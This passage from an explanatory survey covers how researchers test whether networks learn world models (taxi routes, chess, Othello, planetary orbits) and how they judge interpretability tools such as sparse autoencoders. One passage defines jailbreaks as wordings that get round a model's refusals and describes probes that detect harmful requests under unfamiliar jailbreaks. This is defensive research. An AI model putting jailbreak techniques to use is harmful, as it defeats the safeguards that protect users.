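| Long trips with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Trips completed despite frequent adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 52.4% | 69.1% |

These results support the idea that the model often fails because it loses track of the taxi's position. This does not explain every failure, since more than a quarter of the detour trips still went wrong. The repair is also not much use to a driver, because the researchers had to work out the taxi's true position from the real map.

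### What the compression score measured

Beckmann and colleagues tested whether a low compression score means that the model fails to represent two routes as ending at the same place. In all 146 pairs of routes they checked, including the 94 that failed the compression test, they could read the correct shared intersection from the activations at the end of both routes.

They then chose 60 intersections, fixed two 12-move routes to each, and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 when the destination was 1 to 4 moves away and 0.167 when it was 61 to 99 moves away. Across all the distances they tried, the activations still gave the correct position at the end of both routes in 419 of 420 cases.

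The score fell because it depends on what happens after the two routes meet. A pair fails if a single step in any of the 30 sampled continuations drops below the cut-off. The typical continuation had 17 moves for the nearest destinations and 85 for the farthest, so the model had five times as many chances to fail. But if the risk per move had stayed the same and the moves were independent, the score would have fallen only to about $0.983^5$, or 0.92, so most of the drop must have come from moves becoming less reliable. Illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand as the continuations led into the long, distant trips on which the position signal weakens.

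The compression score can also be misleadingly high, because a model can give two histories the same continuations even when those continuations are wrong. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller model and tested it throughout. At one early stage it scored 0.404 on compression, although only 1.8 per cent of its trips stayed on real streets.

### The models trained on purposeful routes

The more favourable verdict applies only to models trained on random walks. When Beckmann and colleagues used the same method on the other two models, they could read the position with at least 90 per cent accuracy for only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17.1 per cent in the noisy-route model. Both models had a working goal compass but completed almost no trips when detours were frequent.

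The result partly depends on how the researchers read the taxi's position from the model. A trained probe was 92 per cent accurate on the shortest-route model, about as accurate as the one Vafa and colleagues used. But when Beckmann and colleagues used the probe's directions to edit the taxi's position, the model made the intended move only 20.5 per cent of the time. Here the outside tests indicated the model's weaknesses better than the probe's accuracy did. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still uses this shortest-route data and the distinction metrics to evaluate newer training methods.

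A smaller model can navigate better than a larger one. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained narrower transformers on the random walks. They trained one of these to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. Beckmann and colleagues found that the narrower models completed about 78 per cent of trips with frequent detours, compared with 63 per cent for the larger one, and lost track of their position less often. The narrower models had also trained for six passes through the data instead of one, which may explain some of the improvement. Their compression scores were hardly any better, at 0.52 and 0.56, so this metric alone would have given little sign that they navigated better.

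### What the revision changes for a user

Vafa and colleagues wrote that their models were "very far from recovering the true street map". Evidence from inside the network makes this claim hard to maintain for the random-walk model. But their practical warning still stands, because a model with an excellent record on familiar routes may fail on slightly different ones. Even if the model has an accurate map and only tracks its position on that map incorrectly, the passenger still receives an impossible direction.

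Whether someone should rely on the random-walk model depends on the trips they want to make. It is a reasonable choice for short journeys with occasional detours. Success on those journeys is little evidence that it will work on long ones, because the conditions that weaken the position signal hardly ever arise on short trips.

The distinction matters more to an engineer who wants to improve the model. If the map were wrong, the engineer would need to teach the model the streets. Since the main problem is keeping track of position, training on long trips with distant destinations may help more, as Beckmann and colleagues suggest.

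### Searching for an illegal move

Random detours may miss a network's worst errors, and the compression and distinction scores depend on a cut-off. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) propose searching for errors directly. They call a network *sound* if it chooses a legal next move after every legal sequence of moves. One counterexample disproves soundness, but failing to find one does not prove it.

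They tested the method on chess. An adversary plays White and makes only legal moves, while the network plays Black. Let $s$ be the game so far, $W(s)$ the set of legal next moves, and $M(b \mid s)$ the probability that the network gives to move $b$. The strongest adversary chooses

$$a^* = \underset{a \in W(s)}{\arg\max}\ \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa),$$

where $sa$ is the game after White plays $a$. In other words, it picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. The attack succeeds if the network then plays an illegal move or declares the game over too early.

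Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks on six collections of games and attacked each from 1,000 openings. One network, trained in the usual way on 10 million random games, made legal moves 99.86 per cent of the time in ordinary test games. That is about one error every 700 moves, or an error in roughly one game in eight if errors are independent. The strongest adversary forced an error in 97 per cent of games. The figure was 67 per cent when White played at random and 52 per cent when White always played the move that the network considered least likely, as in Vafa and colleagues' adversarial detours. In about half of the forced errors, the network ended the game prematurely rather than making an illegal move.

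These percentages do not measure how often an ordinary player would encounter an error, because the adversary searches for errors. Some attacks also took the networks outside their training conditions. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many networks became very unreliable in games longer than that.

Another adversary chose moves that made a linear probe misread the board. Against the same network, it succeeded in only 54 per cent of games, less often than random play. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board the probe reads has little influence on the network's moves. In the Othello results, by contrast, editing the board changed the predictions. But their probe read only the last layer, so the network might still use a board representation in earlier layers.

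A network trained in the usual way on 16 million human games from the website Lichess seemed to follow the rules much more reliably, but this depended on positions resembling those in human games. From familiar openings, the strongest adversary forced an error in fewer than 40 per cent of games. When each game began with 60 random legal moves, the adversary forced an error in 86 per cent.

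## Testing whether a learned model carries over to new questions

Tests on routes and games check how well a network does the task it learned. Developers often want to adapt a trained network to a different task, and a good internal model of the environment should make this easier. Suppose one taxi driver knows a city's street plan and another has only memorised routes. If both learn that parking on a certain street costs money, the first can apply this to every route that ends there, while the second has to learn about the charge separately for each route.

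*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) bases a test, the *inductive bias probe*, on this idea. An *inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations to others when its data fit many of them. A network that has learned the environment's states should generalise from each example to other inputs that lead to the same state.

### How the inductive bias probe works

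The researchers first choose a candidate for the state, such as the position of the discs on an Othello board. Then they follow these steps:

1. They invent a task by giving each state an answer, 0 or 1, at random.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the network on a few inputs, each labelled with the answer for its state.
3. They record the copy's answers for other inputs.
4. They repeat this with new random answers and a fresh copy of the network. Vafa and colleagues used 100 tasks with 100 examples each.
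5. They check how often the copies gave the same answer to two inputs in the same state, and to two inputs in different states.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that input $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the network's answer to $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The score for respecting states, *R-IB*, is

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j)\ \big|\ \phi(X_i)=\phi(X_j)\big),$$

and the score for distinguishing them, *D-IB*, is

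$$\text{D-IB} = 1-P\big(\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j)\ \big|\ \phi(X_i)\neq\phi(X_j)\big).$$

One of the test environments is a line of numbered positions. An agent starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. Suppose a task gives position 2 the answer $a$ and position 3 the answer $b$. The researchers fine-tune two networks on only two examples, "right" with answer $a$ and "stay, right, right" with answer $b$. One network generalises from the final position and the other from the first move:

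| Moves | Final position | Answer based on position | Answer based on first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | $a$ | $a$ |
| Stay, right | 2 | $a$ | $b$ |
| Right, right | 3 | $b$ | $a$ |
| Stay, right, right | 3 | $b$ | $b$ |

Both networks fit the two examples perfectly and differ only on the other two inputs. Over many random tasks, $a$ and $b$ are equal half the time. The network that uses position always gives the same answer to inputs in the same state, so its R-IB is 1. Its D-IB is 0.5, the best possible for a network that gets every answer right, because different states often have the same answer by chance. The network that uses the first move has an R-IB of 0.5 and a D-IB of 0.25. A network that gave every input the same answer would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0, so the test needs both scores. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0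 is no better than an uninformative model.

The scores depend only on whether two states are equal, so unlike the results of the linear probes for Othello, they are the same whether researchers label discs by colour or by owner. The test can't discover the right states by itself, so researchers still have to propose them.

### Scores for lines and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues tested five kinds of network. Besides transformers, they included two older recurrent designs, the RNN and the LSTM, which carry an internal state forward from step to step, and two newer designs called Mamba and Mamba-2 that also carry a state forward. After training, every network's top prediction was always legal on a line of five positions, and legal at least 99.2 per cent of the time in Othello. Their scores on the inductive bias probe were much less impressive:

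| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Scores were higher on shorter lines and also depended on the amount of fine-tuning. When the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 10 to 500, the transformer's R-IB in Othello fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85.

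The researchers divided pairs of different boards into those with the same legal next moves and those with different ones, to find out what the networks generalised from instead of the full board. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for the first group and 0.63 for the second, so it was more likely to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same moves. All five networks showed this pattern in both environments. The researchers also fine-tuned a Mamba network to write out the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. The taxi model's similar encodings for intersections with the same legal moves may reflect the same tendency.

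On the line, positions 2 and 3 both allow all three moves, but an agent can move left twice from position 3 and only once from position 2. A recurrent network that never makes an illegal move must keep track of this difference in its internal state. If its answers on a new task partly treat the two positions as the same, the network represents the difference but does not fully use it when learning from a few examples. The same may be true of Othello-GPT, since editing its internal representation of the board changed its moves.

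### Do better scores mean better transfer?

To see whether the scores matter in practice, Vafa and colleagues trained the networks on three new questions about Othello boards: which colour had more discs, whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half, and how black's discs were balanced along the edges. Earlier training on game moves improved accuracy on all three questions for all five kinds of network. On the first question, the transformer with this earlier training reached 95.6 per cent, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights.

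Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks with better probe scores transfer better. Their evidence is a set of correlations, from 0.46 to 0.97, between performance on the new questions and the ratio

$$\frac{\text{R-IB}}{1-\text{D-IB}},$$

which rises with both scores. However, they report these correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten networks, five with earlier training and five without, reproduces the figures for accuracy but with a minus sign. Networks with a higher ratio were *less* accurate on the new questions.

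Much of the negative correlation is due to the untrained RNN, whose D-IB of 0.99 gave it a ratio about five times as high as any other network's, but the correlations remain negative without it. A network can get a high D-IB by giving nearly arbitrary answers, since these differ between states as often as random labels do. R-IB alone rises with accuracy, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.77 across the three questions. A developer who wants to know whether a network will be useful for a new task should therefore give more weight to a direct trial than to the combined score.

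### Accurate orbits and false laws of gravity

In the paper's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would make the step from Johannes Kepler's discovery to Isaac Newton's. In the seventeenth century, Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let him predict its path accurately. Newton later derived such orbits from a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems.

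The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, ignoring the planets' small effects on one another. They recorded each simulation as a sequence of positions, taken either every week or every six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in these sequences, which contained 20 billion tokens (the units a transformer reads). On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

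In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These are continuous, so the researchers used a more general version of the probe. They created 100 tasks whose answers were weighted sums of the numbers in the state. For pairs of inputs, they compared the distance between the fine-tuned network's two answers with the distance between those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

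They also asked the network about gravity directly. The force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a sun of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 1 per cent of the true forces along the orbits of the planets in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. An oracle that predicted each force from the two most similar known states did well with the same data.

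Next, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its predictions. The search produced a different incorrect formula for each of five samples of predictions. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples of the oracle's predictions.

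Vafa and colleagues write that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but all five samples came from a single fine-tuned network, which computes the same function every time. A search for a short formula always returns one, even if none fits the predictions well, and in that case small differences between samples can change the result completely. The five formulas are therefore good evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had learned five other laws.

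The researchers saw a similar failure when they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and let it see part of each test orbit during fine-tuning. They also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) ten force values from each of five orbits without explaining what the values were. Most of the models' estimates for the other points were poor, though this was a small trial and newer models may do better.

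### The network's poor map of space

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that the way the network received its data made Newton's law unnecessarily hard to learn. They examined the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released, which received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins rather than as an ordinary number. Each bin had its own list of 768 numbers, which started out random. Before training, neighbouring bins were therefore as unrelated as bins on opposite sides of the solar system, and the network had to learn which ones were close together.

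Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in these lists that matched the true coordinate, and the best they found had an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. When they used such directions to draw a circular orbit, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on distance, so it is hard for a network to calculate from a poor map of space. Liu and colleagues accept that the network might store a better map in a form that a linear probe can't read. Its accurate orbits suggest that it did recover enough spatial information somewhere to predict them.

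To find out how much data a good map requires, they trained small transformers on simple waves. With $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the quality of the map approximately followed

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins reduces the data needed but makes each position less precise.

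Giving the network continuous coordinates avoids the problem, but Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues found that the likely reason is that small errors accumulate over a long path, and continuous predictions can drift until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Rounding to a bin removes some of these errors. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks with continuous coordinates predicted orbits better than those with bins for every amount of training data tested.

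### Two steps of history or a hundred

Better coordinates alone did not lead the network to Newton's law. When the network could use the previous 100 positions, linear probes recovered the force from its activations with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, and the shape and orientation of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998. The network seemed to fit a curve to the planet's past path and continue it.

Liu and colleagues then limited the network to the two most recent positions. If the time step $\Delta t$ is short, the next position is approximately

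$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2, \qquad \vec a_t = -GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{\lVert\vec r_t\rVert^3},$$

where $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun, $\vec a_t$ is its acceleration and $M$ is the sun's mass. The first two terms repeat the last step, and the third adds the effect of gravity. Two positions are therefore enough if the network can work out the acceleration. With this limit, probes read the force at about 0.999, but the ellipse only at about 0.9. As the researchers lengthened the context from 2 steps to 100, the force gradually became harder to read and the ellipse easier.

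The high score for forces does not show that the network calculated the force before predicting the next position. Rearranging the formula gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions, so a linear probe could find it in any activation that held the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next. Liu and colleagues did not edit the force to see whether the predicted path changed, and they did not repeat the fine-tuning test that the original network had failed.

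Their data was also simpler because every orbit had the same value of $GM$, which made the acceleration depend only on position. In the data used by Vafa and colleagues, the sun's mass varied and the network was not given it. Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but a network would need at least a third to infer how strongly an unknown sun attracts it. A network with a two-step context therefore could not solve the original problem.

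### The better forecaster and the more general law

The network with 100 steps of context predicted orbits more accurately than the one with two. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, since a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. This resembles the advantage of a lower-variance model. Someone predicting planets' positions on ordinary orbits therefore has good reason to choose the 100-step network, whether or not it represents gravity.

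The network's record of accurate forecasts does not justify using it to estimate forces, which is a different purpose. Accurate forecasts could not have revealed poor force estimates, because on ordinary orbits a good ellipse and a good law of gravity predict the same path. Poor force estimates would also not be a reason to reject the network for forecasting.

Liu and colleagues speculate that the force model would generalise further beyond the training data. This is plausible because an ellipse describes only a closed orbit, whereas the law of gravity also applies to a comet that passes the sun once and never returns. To test the conjecture, researchers could train a two-step and a 100-step network on the same closed orbits, with continuous coordinates and noisy contexts, and have both predict the paths of such comets around the same sun. If the comets stayed within distances covered in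 training, the correct acceleration at every point would be familiar, but the shape of the path would be new. If the conjecture is right, the two-step network's error would rise less than the 100-step network's.

A short memory might help for other reasons, so the researchers should also fine-tune both networks on a few forces from ordinary orbits and test them on the comets. For comparison, they could train both networks to predict when a planet will next be closest to the sun. If the 100-step network learned this more easily, each network would be better suited to some new questions.

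### A partial test on changed orbits

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) carried out part of such a test in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained transformers about the size of the original on simulated orbits and changed what the networks learned or how they received positions. Some networks also learned to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Others worked with positions relative to the star, and some of these had an added "temporal" task of predicting how their internal state for a planet would change from one time step to the next. A "pairwise" version had an added component that calculated the bodies' relative positions and motions.

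The researchers fine-tuned each network on 25 known forces from each of 16 orbits and tested it on other points. They then tested it, without further training, on more elongated orbits and on orbits around a star with twice the mass. The force scores below are 1 if the predicted force always points in the right direction and 0 if it is on average at right angles to the true force. Forecast errors are average squared errors in astronomical units squared (one astronomical unit is the distance between the Earth and the sun).

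| Network | Forecast error | Force direction | More elongated orbits | Double stellar mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.08 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Standard with angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Relative positions | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Relative positions with temporal task | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Pairwise | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The pairwise network made the best forecasts but gave the least accurate force directions on the original orbits. Learning angular momentum greatly reduced the standard network's average forecast error but made its force directions less accurate on elongated orbits. The temporal task improved both forecasts and forces. Even so, a developer could not have used the forecasts to choose the best network for forces.

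The force scores come from a single training run of each network and vary widely between orbits, so small differences mean little. The forecast errors are averages over three runs, and the standard network's runs differed greatly from one another. Doubling the star's mass is also a weak test, because gravity still pulls the planet towards the star, and a network can get the direction right without accounting for the doubled force.

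In a separate test, Christou and colleagues left four of the networks unchanged and trained linear probes to read the planet's acceleration from them. The probes' errors were 98.7 to 99.4 per cent of the error from always answering zero. The pairwise network had less than a third of the forecast error of the network with relative positions, but the planet's acceleration was no easier to read from it. All these networks still divided positions into bins and could use the whole history, the two features that Liu and colleagues blamed for the missing forces. The results therefore fit their explanation but do not show whether a two-step network would do better on unfamiliar orbits.

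## Simplified descriptions of networks judged by the tasks they help with

Christou and colleagues could compare their networks with the known law of gravity, but researchers who study a language model have no list of the concepts it really uses. So they often judge a description of the model by whether it helps them do something, such as spot harmful requests or change what the model writes about. The most popular descriptions rest on assumptions that researchers know to be partly false.

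### Concepts as directions

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, summarise the *linear representation hypothesis* as the claim that linear subspaces of a network's activations encode concepts. In the simplest case a concept is a single direction, and a researcher can find it by subtracting two averages. If $\bar h^+$ is the average activation on texts about baseball and $\bar h^-$ the average on other texts, the direction is

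$$w = \bar h^+ - \bar h^-.$$

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging $(3, 1)$ on baseball texts and $(1, 1)$ on the rest. Then $w = (2, 0)$, so only the first number helps tell the texts apart. The researcher can detect baseball in a new text with activation $h$ by computing the weighted sum $h \cdot w$. To *steer* the model towards baseball, they add a multiple of $w$ to its activations while it writes.

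This description leaves out any structure that does not lie along a line, such as the circles on which some models represent numbers. It also leaves out combinations of directions, which is why a linear probe could read "mine" and "theirs" from Othello-GPT but not black and white. The directions also overlap, as they did for the intersections in the taxi model, because a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Adding the direction for baseball may therefore also add a little of another concept.

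### Activations as sums of a few features

To use the method above, a researcher has to choose a concept and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder needs neither. For each activation $x$, its first half computes a list $z$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its second half multiplies each strength $z_i$ by that feature's direction $d_i$ and adds up the results:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i,$$

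where $b$ is a constant vector. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for computing $z$ to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_0.$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second, $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the number of active features and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes two common alternatives, which penalise the sum of the features' strengths or keep only the $K$ strongest features.

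The reconstruction is rarely perfect, so the full description is $x = \hat x + e$, where $e$ is an unexplained remainder. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, with $b = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Two features can reproduce the activation $(3, 4.5)$ exactly, with a penalty of 0.2. The third direction alone, with a strength of 5.4, gives $(3.24, 4.32)$. Its squared error of 0.09 and penalty of 0.1 add up to 0.19. The description with the lower total therefore uses one feature and leaves a remainder of $(-0.24, 0.18)$. Training penalises the size of this remainder, not its effect on the network's output, so even a small remainder may contain information that later layers use.

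The features also come without names. Researchers usually collect the texts on which a feature is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. The answer can be wrong even when the feature is useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that picked out Italian places almost perfectly but was automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Paulo and Belrose (2026) reported that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, so it is hard to regard any one dictionary as the list of concepts the network uses.

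### A simpler network in place of the original

A list of features describes what a network represents at one layer, but not how it computes each layer's representation from the previous one. To study this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a *replacement model* in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They kept the transformer's attention heads and replaced its MLPs, which process each position separately, with a *cross-layer transcoder*. This is related to a sparse autoencoder, but each of its features reads from one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

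The largest replacement tested for a small 18-layer language model had 10 million features. It gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases, using only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident. The replacement falls short partly because errors compound from layer to layer, much as a planning model's errors compound from step to step.

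To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add corrections. At every layer and position, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction as an error term. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine the positions each head reads from, at their values in the original run. The corrected model then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way. A navigation company could similarly make its flat map give the exact time for one journey by adding the measured delay, without learning that a hill caused it.

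With the attention patterns fixed, the researchers can calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one and draw the result as a graph. In one example, the model reads the name of a fictional organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by a bracket and the letter N, and completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" strengthen features that promote the letters D, A and G, while "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the attention heads look, which their method does not explain.

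The full graphs are too large to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes often remain. When they changed features in the original model, the effects generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

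How much a simplified description can leave out depends on which outputs matter to its user. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for, at each size, the part of a model that best approximates the full model's output. A small part, mostly from the early layers, was enough to reconstruct the most probable next tokens. Such a part may help explain why a model gave its usual answer, but it is less useful to someone worried about an answer the model gives once in 10,000 times.

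### What a description is worth

A description is useful for a decision if it leads to a better choice. Let $a$ be an action, $\omega$ the true condition of the system, $u(a,\omega)$ the payoff and $d$ the information that the description provides. Its value is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_d\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,\omega)\mid d\big]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,\omega)\big],$$

the expected payoff of the best choice with the description minus that of the best choice without it.

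Suppose one in ten of a developer's AI systems has a hidden fault. Deploying a sound system gains 10, deploying a faulty one loses 100, and withholding a system gives 0. Without further information, deploying a system has an expected payoff of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100 = -1$, so the developer should withhold them all.

Suppose researchers use a description of the systems' internals to build a detector that flags 80 per cent of faulty systems and 10 per cent of sound ones. Out of 100 systems, the detector flags 9 sound and 8 faulty ones, which the developer should withhold. The other 81 sound and 2 faulty systems pass, and deploying them gains $810 - 200 = 610$. The detector is therefore worth 6.1 per system, averaged over all 100.

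| Faulty systems flagged | Faulty systems that pass, out of 100 tested | Correct verdicts | Payoff per system if the developer deploys those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 89% | 6.1 |
| 20% | 8 | 83% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 9 | 82% | −0.9 |

If new conditions cut detection to 20 per cent, the detector's value is only 0.1. Its share of correct verdicts falls by only six percentage points, because most systems are sound and it still passes most of those. A detector that never flagged anything would have no value, yet it would be right 90 per cent of the time, more often than any detector in the table.

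The last row shows a loss, although $V$ can never be negative. The formula for $V$ assumes that the developer knows how reliable the detector is and would ignore it if it didn't help. A developer who still believes that it catches 80 per cent of faults will keep deploying whatever passes, and would do better without the detector.

The value of a simplified description also depends on what other methods are available. If a simple linear probe already catches 80 per cent of faults, a sparse autoencoder that catches the same 80 per cent at the same rate of false alarms adds nothing to fault detection, even if its features are interesting. A fair test therefore has to compare the new method with the best simple one.

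### Sparse autoencoders against simple methods

Kantamneni and colleagues made this comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they ran the text through Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, and took the activation at the last token. They picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a probe on those features alone. The other methods, including ordinary linear probes, used the original activation.

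They imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on validation data, keeps the best one for each task and then applies it to new data. If sparse autoencoders are useful, adding them to this practitioner's options should improve the results. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower performance when it does better on the validation data than it does on new data.

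The researchers had expected the autoencoders to help most in difficult conditions, because a probe using a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. They found no average improvement with small training sets, rare "yes" examples or wrong labels. On eight tasks whose test texts differed from the training texts, the autoencoder probes often did worse than an ordinary linear probe. In one of these tasks, recognising the phrase "living room", a single feature scored 0.99 in English (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) but only 0.64 in French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its label mentioned living rooms but did not indicate this limit.

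The autoencoder probes did better in some early results. They won on 19.6 per cent of the tasks tested when they could use every token of a text, up from 2.2 per cent when they could use only the last. That figure fell to 8.7 per cent after the researchers gave the ordinary probes a good way to use every token too. In a blog post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team recalled that this happened repeatedly, and that they had wanted the autoencoders to win.

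Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test in 2025 on a task closer to safety work. They trained probes to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful, then tested them on new datasets with unfamiliar *jailbreaks*, wordings designed to get round a model's refusals. The tests also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together could fit them and did well on similar new prompts, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

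Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the reconstruction $\hat x$ instead of the activation $x$, and these did worse on unfamiliar data too, which suggests that some of the information about harmful intent was in the remainder. It does not show whether the autoencoder had missed a concept that the model uses, or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the linear probe had found a useful mixture. The answer matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how the model works, but makes little difference to a developer who wants to catch harmful requests.

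AxBench compared methods for detecting and steering, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma. A language model gave each steered text three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

| Method | Detection (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
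|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| A direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
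| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Labelled examples made the autoencoder far better at detection, so the automatic labels account for much of its poor score there. The labelled examples did not improve its steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors and one of the worst methods for steering, so success at one task is weak evidence of a direction's usefulness for the other. Wu and colleagues chose the concepts from the autoencoders' own lists of labels. Those lists lean towards particular words and often miss more abstract ideas, so choosing from them may not have favoured the autoencoders.

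Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". After excluding rare tags and features with little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches. To steer the model, they fixed the chosen feature at a new strength and rebuilt the activation from the features. They then added back the remainder $e$, the part of the original activation that the autoencoder did not reconstruct, so that the edit would not erase it.

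Steering with features from several forums did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Removing the filter for a feature's effect on the output lowered the scores only modestly, so most of the selected features changed the text in the way their tags suggested, even though the tags came from correlations. However, Jørgensen and Hansen selected the features that best matched a tag, so their result shows that some features are good for steering, not that an autoencoder will contain a good one for every concept a user has in mind. They call feature steering a form of controlled damage to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

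### Finding what nobody thought to look for

In all these tests, the researchers knew the concept in advance. Peng and colleagues argue that such tests are poorly suited to showing the benefits of sparse autoencoders, because a researcher who already knows the concept, such as basketball players, can collect examples and train a probe to detect it. This doesn't work for a researcher trying to find out which features of a headline make people click on it, since they don't yet know which concepts to look for. An autoencoder gives them a long list of candidates, and they can check which ones predict clicks.

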